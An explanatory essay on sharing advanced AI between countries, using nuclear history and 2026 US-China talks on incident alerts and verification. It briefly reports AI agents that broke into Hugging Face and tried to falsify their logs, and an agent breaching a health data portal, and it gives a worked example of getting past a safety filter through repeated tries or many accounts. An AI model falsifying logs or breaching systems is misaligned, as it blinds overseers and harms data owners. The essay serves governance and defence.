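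The Soviet Union abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, according to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. It tested its own bomb in August 1949. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Most AI researchers who study the plan treat its failure as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), although Emery-Xu and colleagues revived the idea of international control in 2024.

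### Atoms for Peace

By December 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb too, so the United States had less to gain from secrecy. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech that month, President Eisenhower proposed that governments give nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it in power stations, medicine and farming. The speech led to the IAEA, but the great powers never gave the agency much material. They mostly supplied reactors, fuel and training to other countries directly, and the agency became better known for its inspections.

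In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement was older than the IAEA and didn't provide for inspections. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel, and in May 1974 it exploded a device that it described as peaceful.

Canada cut off its nuclear help, and the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. From 1978 the United States sold nuclear technology only to countries that accepted inspections at all their nuclear sites, including those built without American help. The suppliers' group adopted the same condition in 1992.

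### Did the help spread the bomb?

India's test shows that peaceful help can contribute to a bomb, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced a military threat. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists.

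*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) counted only sensitive help: bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants that can produce it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) looked at countries that were running or building nuclear power stations.

| | Fuhrmann | Kroenig | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as sharing | Any civilian nuclear agreement | Sensitive help, which 12 countries received | A power reactor, running or under construction |
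| Years | 1950–2000 | 1945–2000 | 1954–2000 |
| Finding | More weapons programmes and more bombs | About eight times the risk of acquiring the bomb | No clear effect on starting a weapons programme |

Kroenig estimated how sensitive nuclear help changed a country's annual risk of acquiring the bomb, after allowing for its wealth, industry, rivals and allies. An eightfold increase in a 0.1% annual risk would raise the chance over 20 years from 2% to about 15%. Countries that want a bomb are also more likely to seek such help, which could exaggerate the effect. But when he looked only at the 18 countries with weapons programmes, sensitive help still made success more than four times as likely.

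Kroenig's finding rests on very few cases. Only three of the twelve recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, had the bomb by 2000, and the result is no longer statistically significant if any two of them are removed. His standard error implies that the true increase could be from about twofold to 28-fold. The case histories make the direction of the effect easier to believe than its size. France built Israel a reactor and a plant to extract plutonium, and China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enriched uranium.

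Kroenig also tested whether help with ordinary reactors had the same effect, and it seemed to make countries less likely to get the bomb. He suggested that countries might be giving up weapons in return for peaceful technology, which is the bargain at the centre of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This finding contradicts Fuhrmann's warning about harmless-looking help, and Kroenig was one of four critics who replied to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (2010).

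Miller found no statistically significant link between power reactors and weapons programmes after he allowed for countries' wealth and industry. His raw figures do seem to support Fuhrmann: countries with a power reactor running or under construction started weapons programmes at a rate of 0.51% a year, compared with 0.20% for other countries. But those rates are based on only about four programmes in the first group and eleven in the second, and countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial. In seven of Miller's nine versions of the test, reactors were associated with fewer weapons programmes. With so few cases, the tests could still miss a moderate effect in either direction.

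Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never started building a power station. Some governments may also have sought civilian help because they already wanted a bomb. Of the ten countries that had an energy programme while they pursued weapons, only five had started the energy programme first.

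### Why power stations can restrain a country

Miller thinks two restraints offset the technical advantage a nuclear industry gives a country. The first is that the industry attracts attention. American intelligence agencies underestimated a country's weapons programme in 15% of their assessments if it had power reactors, and in 52% if it didn't. In any year, countries that pursued the bomb alongside nuclear power were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions.

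The second restraint is dependence on foreign fuel. Sweden began its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a weapon. By the early 1960s, its officials had found that the cheapest reactors ran on enriched uranium, which Sweden would have to buy from the United States and let Americans inspect. The United States had kept the price low to encourage such arrangements. In Taiwan, most officials at a 1977 meeting wanted to accept American demands because nuclear power would soon supply half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

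Sweden and Taiwan were both on good terms with the United States, which made them easier to persuade. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all built bombs while they had energy programmes. The reactors planned for North Korea might have made it dependent on foreign fuel too, but the funders never finished them. Still, a supplier can stop selling fuel but can't take back a design, and the evidence is better for restricting enrichment plants and bomb designs than for refusing all nuclear cooperation.

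### Three things an AI project can share

Members of an AI project face a similar choice. They could share only what the AI produces, let each other use it under supervision, or hand over the model itself.

| What members share | What a member gains | What it could misuse | Can the others withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results, such as a vaccine or a dataset | The finished product, without needing the AI | Usually little, but some data on viruses or software flaws would help an attacker | No |
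| Use of a model under supervision | Answers to its own questions | Harmful requests that look innocent, or answers it collects to train a model of its own | Yes, immediately, except for what it has already learned |
| The model itself | Full control, with no need to rely on a supplier | Everything the model can do, after removing the safeguards | No |

A project that shares only its results carries the least risk, since a result such as a malaria vaccine can safely be given to almost anyone. The work behind a result can be more dangerous. For example, the Soviet army reportedly made a weapon from a strain collected during the campaign to eradicate smallpox. Partners in a vaccine project could publish the vaccine but restrict access to the experiments that show how a virus might evade it.

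A company that supervises the use of its model can offer some of the model's abilities and withhold others. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced requests about cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers got the full cyber functions. Anthropic also restricts access to Claude Mythos 5, and said in June that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced groups that intend harm. A foreign laboratory could therefore use a model to design drugs without getting a tool for breaking into computers.

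Such restrictions also hurt defenders. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so a government outside the chosen group has to wait for someone else to find the flaws in its systems. Supervision may also let the supplier see what its users ask, and a health ministry may not want to send patient records to a company in a rival country.

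How well supervision works depends on whether the supplier knows its users. Suppose a filter catches 95% of harmful requests. Someone who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one request through. If the supplier cuts users off the first time it catches them, that chance falls to 5%. But it returns to 64% if the user can open 20 accounts. Governments in a shared project could make each member responsible for its own users, which would make new accounts harder to get.

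A member that has the model's weights can run it without any filter and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Copying the weights is also much easier than copying an enrichment plant. But the member can also adapt the model to its own languages, keep its data at home and keep using the model if the partnership ends. A sensible compromise might be to share the weights of older or specialised models and offer only supervised use of the most capable ones.

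If superintelligence becomes cheap, the threat to withdraw access will lose much of its force. The United States could pressure Taiwan because few countries sold nuclear fuel, and only twelve made it for the most common type of reactor even when Miller wrote. A country that can download an equally capable model, or buy one elsewhere, has little to fear from a supplier's threat. Supervision would then mainly protect the newest models, during the months or years before others catch up.

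### Proposals to share the benefits

Some people argue for sharing AI on moral grounds, whether or not it improves relations. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They give the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. During that time, mothers and babies died whom the forceps might have saved.

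Gabriel and Kasirzadeh expect that sharing AI will take several methods, including open research, released models, free services and help from governments. These methods carry very different risks, but the two defend only a claim to AI's benefits, which a vaccine or a free service could provide without handing over the model. One of their five arguments rests on human rights, and they accept that it weakens once people's basic needs are met. That argument therefore gives a poor country a strong claim to malaria drugs, and a great power a much weaker claim to a rival's best model.

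Other proposals offer benefits in return for restraint, as Atoms for Peace did. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes how offering AI resources could attract countries that are behind in AI to a safety treaty. Citing Dennis and colleagues, the review adds that leading countries might agree to this because it would bring them customers. Ho and colleagues proposed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to give more countries access to advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a consortium whose members would receive economic benefits and greater safety, but not necessarily access to the central laboratory's research.

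### When withholding creates a rival

Refusing to share has dangers too. In August 1946, two months after Baruch's speech, the United States passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. The next year Britain decided to make its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. It would probably have wanted one anyway, but the law gave it another reason not to rely on the Americans.

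The Soviet Union helped China with uranium and plutonium plants from 1958 to 1960, then withdrew its experts as relations broke down. It had already shared too much to stop China from building a bomb, which China tested in 1964. Cutting off help also made China, a resentful partner, more independent.

The American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 had a milder effect of the same kind: they gave European governments a stronger reason to want their own models. Secrecy may not delay rivals for long either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises the argument of the philosopher Toby Ord, who expects the key ideas behind powerful AI to leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as wartime Los Alamos, with rivals close behind.

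A supplier that can cut off access has some power over its partners, but if they expect it to use that power arbitrarily, they will try to do without the supplier. The IAEA has partly solved this problem for nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve in Kazakhstan of low-enriched uranium that a member can buy if its normal supply fails and it has kept to its inspection agreements. Partners in an AI project could likewise agree in advance which violations would end a member's access, and let a joint body decide whether one had occurred. They could also do as the United States did with Sweden, and make supervised use so cheap that few countries would bother to build a rival model. Supervised use might satisfy a government that wants AI for its hospitals, but probably not one that wants it for its army.

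## Would the United States and China join the same project?

The United States and China already share one large project, the ITER fusion reactor. A laboratory in Beijing also sequenced about 1% of the human genome for the Human Genome Project. But both countries joined those projects when Washington worried less about China's rise, and armies weren't competing for the results. Anyone planning a new project would first have to decide whether to invite both.

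### A small club or an open project?

A few friendly governments can start a project quickly because they have less to negotiate and already trust each other with some secrets. A project open to every country has a wider reach, but it takes longer to agree on, and its planners have to assume that some members will pass on what they learn. How much a project loses without the United States or China depends on its purpose.

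| Project | If the United States or China stays out |
|---|---|
| Designing a vaccine or deflecting an asteroid | Little changes, because the other country can do the work and pay for it |
| Building a fusion reactor | The remaining partners pay more |
| Removing carbon dioxide from the air | The project loses a major funder, but every tonne removed still helps |
| Warning of outbreaks | The network works elsewhere but may miss outbreaks that start in the absent country |
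| Limiting the most capable AI | The limit probably fails, because the absent country can build what the others have given up |

Limits on AI are the hardest case. The United States and China produce far more notable AI models than any other country, so each would expect the other to overtake it if it accepted a limit alone.

A project can also begin with friendly countries and admit others later, as Intelsat did. But the founders write the rules, and a rival that arrives late must accept them or stay out, as the Soviet Union did.

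### An American club and a Chinese invitation

President Trump started the Genesis Mission with an executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, a growth rate of about 7% a year. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will connect supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and datasets for work on energy, basic science and national security. The department put about $320 million into AI for science in December 2025 and signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In July 2026 it announced more than $800 million in commitments from partners.

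Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026. Each government plans to spend $500 million over five years, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, biotechnology and laboratories run by robots. As in the Human Genome Project, the teams are separate, so a delay in one needn't hold up the others.

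China is unlikely to get a similar offer. The Department of Energy also runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and national security is one of the mission's stated purposes. Leaving China out probably does little harm to the research, since most of it could succeed without Chinese help, but it means the project can't improve relations between the two countries.

China has proposed a body with much wider membership. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, that would coordinate rules for AI and help developing countries use it. Three days earlier the United States had published a plan for winning the AI race. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again that autumn at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific Rim economies, but the organisation still had no published charter.

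The US government shows little interest in such bodies. At this year's APEC summit, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Any American president would find it hard to join an organisation that China designed and hosts, however open its membership. Developing countries have more reason to join, especially if the organisation offers them computing power or training that they can't afford.

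### What American law allows

Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a US budget rule, has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China's government or Chinese-owned companies. They can do such work only if they consult the FBI and then certify to Congress that it won't pass on sensitive technology or involve officials known to have abused human rights.

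China completed its own space station in 2022. It had planned one since 1992, so the Wolf Amendment didn't cause this. But the United States and China never came to depend on each other in orbit as the United States and Russia do on the International Space Station.

The exception occasionally works. In 2023 NASA used it to let NASA-funded researchers apply for Moon rocks that a Chinese probe had brought back. In 2025 China agreed to lend samples to Brown University and Stony Brook University.

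The amendment covers bilateral work, so NASA can more easily join a project with twenty members than one with China alone. This is a practical reason for open membership, at least for space projects.

The second legal barrier is a science agreement, signed by Deng Xiaoping and President Carter in 1979, that used to make cooperation easier. In the 1990s American and Chinese health researchers followed almost 250,000 women in China and showed that taking folic acid around the time of conception prevents many serious defects of the brain and spine. Dozens of countries now require millers to add folic acid to flour. The project had a large global benefit, and it needed cheap pills and many health workers.

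The science agreement between the United States and China lapsed in August 2024, and the two governments renewed it that December for five years. It now covers only basic research between government bodies and excludes AI and other sensitive technologies. It still allows joint work on influenza or earthquakes, but government laboratories that wanted to study AI safety together would probably need a separate agreement.

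A joint project might also need permission to share computers. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced AI chips, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. A project that ran on American machines could easily conflict with that rule.

### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

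On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

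Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington that week. The White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. Trump also made clear that he didn't want to share technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

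In a speech that the Treasury released on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides next to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

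Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they discussed superintelligence without defining it. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

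Bessent described the most specific result the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new agreement would work or how anyone would check it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

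The leaders discussed AI in November and reached an understanding. It is less clear whether officials held the promised exchange, because accounts of the summit don't describe a session in which officials compared testing methods.

Still, the talks continued despite a new chip restriction that China opposed and an alleged spying case involving the chipmaker Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting, and the two presidents plan to meet again in Miami this month. But the talks rely on their personal relationship and may not continue without it.

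### Is this the limit?

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. According to VOA, he reasons that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be satisfied if the two countries began to discuss how each sees the risks.

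Others think the same rivalry makes joint safety work more urgent. QOSHE's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) argues that neither country benefits from a race in which a model from either could cause a catastrophe. *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026) summarises a New York Times article by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who considers the race a dead heat and wants Washington to work with Beijing on safety. He says Chinese firms have got around chip controls by renting computers abroad.

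Much of this disagreement is about whether the controls work. If they do, the United States can hope to keep its lead and has less reason to bargain, whereas it gives up little by bargaining if they don't. November's restrictions on remote access were meant to close the gap Mallaby described, and experts told the Associated Press that the restrictions had closed a significant gap. It is too early to know whether Chinese companies will find another way around the controls.

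Some agreements need little trust between the parties. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* recommends restraints that each side would want to observe anyway, so that a record of keeping them can lead to further restraints. The understanding on military AI may be one of these agreements, since no leader wants software to start a war. It would be harder to keep during a battle in which waiting for a human decision makes a side slower to shoot.

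### A standards body without inspectors

Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, suggests an option between incident alerts and a binding treaty. In *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes an international body that would set AI safety standards and certify which countries meet them. Governments would write the standards into their own laws. Members would trade AI technology, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them, only with countries that complied.

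His model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The leaders of seven rich countries created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It assesses countries' laws and regulators rather than inspecting banks, then lists the countries that fall short, and banks avoid doing business with them. Membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks.

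The plan suits rivals because a summit declaration doesn't need US Senate approval and governments can check each other's laws by reading them. China joined the Task Force in 2007, which shows that such a group can grow to include both powers. Trager expects both countries to join the body he proposes, especially if their trading partners do.

His penalty would probably work less well against these two countries than against most others. A small country that loses access to dollars is in serious trouble. China already can't buy the best American chips, and Bessent says it has ordered few of the second-tier ones it is allowed to buy, so the threat of losing them is weak. The body could offer China better access to chips in return for compliance, but the United States would have to loosen its export controls, which it has just tightened. The Netherlands also seems very unlikely to refuse to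 sell chip-making machines to the United States over lax American safety laws.

Passing a law doesn't guarantee that it works either. In 2011, more than twenty years after the Task Force began, the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system. A country could similarly pass a good law on AI testing and then not enforce it against a company it favours. Trager also proposes collecting data from firms that supply computing power, which would make evasion harder but require countries to reveal more.

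### Ranking three projects by what they reveal

The United States and China could both join a project on outbreak warning, AI incident reporting or verification of AI agreements. The table ranks these projects by how sensitive the information involved is, from least to most.

| Project | What each side would reveal | How the information could hurt it |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak warning | Where people are ill, how many, and the germ's genetic sequence | Other countries blame it or close their borders |
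| AI incident reporting | What its AI did, which systems it entered and how | It admits a failure, and attackers may learn of a flaw |
| Verification of AI agreements | How many advanced chips it has, where they are and something about what they run | A rival learns how strong it is and perhaps how it trains its models |

Early warning of an outbreak has little military value and benefits both countries, so it hardly matters which one gains more. Yet governments have often withheld information about outbreaks. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the COVID-19 virus by the first days of January 2020, but the sequence became public only on 11 January, when a scientist in Shanghai released it without official permission. The authorities closed his laboratory the next day.

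The United States has weakened this kind of cooperation too. Its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cut the agency's Beijing staff by about two-thirds in the years before the pandemic. In January 2026 the United States left the WHO, which runs the worldwide warning system. AI could spot an unusual cluster of illness in clinic records sooner than a doctor would, but a government that fears blame could still withhold the result. The two countries could reduce that fear by promising not to punish a prompt report with a blanket travel ban.

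Incident reporting requires sharing more sensitive information, but the two governments have started this project. They seem to have worried more about an accident that would harm them both than about secrecy. They have had plenty of warning. VOA reports that, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

An alert can help a government tell an accident from an attack. Suppose a Chinese hospital's computers fail, the traces lead to an American AI agent, and Beijing puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30%. Suppose also that Washington sends alerts after 90% of accidents and, as a cover story, after 20% of attacks. An alert would then lower Beijing's estimate to about 9%, while silence would raise it to about 77%.

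A channel could therefore make things worse if a company hides an accident from its own government, because Washington would stay silent without knowing it had anything to report. This supports the view of the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who told VOA that both governments first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

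The other danger is false alerts. If Washington sent one as a cover story after every attack, an alert would not change Beijing's estimate of about 32%. Alerts therefore need evidence that the other side can check. Computer logs may not be enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs.

Verification would reveal the most to a rival about a country's AI. The blog Continuations suggests tracking advanced chips through the few companies that make them, and sending inspectors to data centres as the IAEA sends them to nuclear sites. A rival could use the number of chips to estimate how large a model the country could train. An inspector who saw what the chips were running might learn how the country trains its models.

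Developing the methods would reveal much less than using them. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, but from 2007 they worked out together how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a warhead. They practised on a mock weapon, so Britain gave away no designs. American and Chinese engineers could likewise practise on a small data centre with ordinary chips and a model that anyone can download. Each side would still learn something about what the other's inspectors might miss, which would help it cheat later.

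In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories exchanged visits on arms control and on guarding nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated a security system together in Beijing. The programme ended the next year, after a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing nuclear weapon designs. A similar joint project on AI verification could end the same way, so it would be safer to put the test site in a third country and keep both sides' own models out of it.
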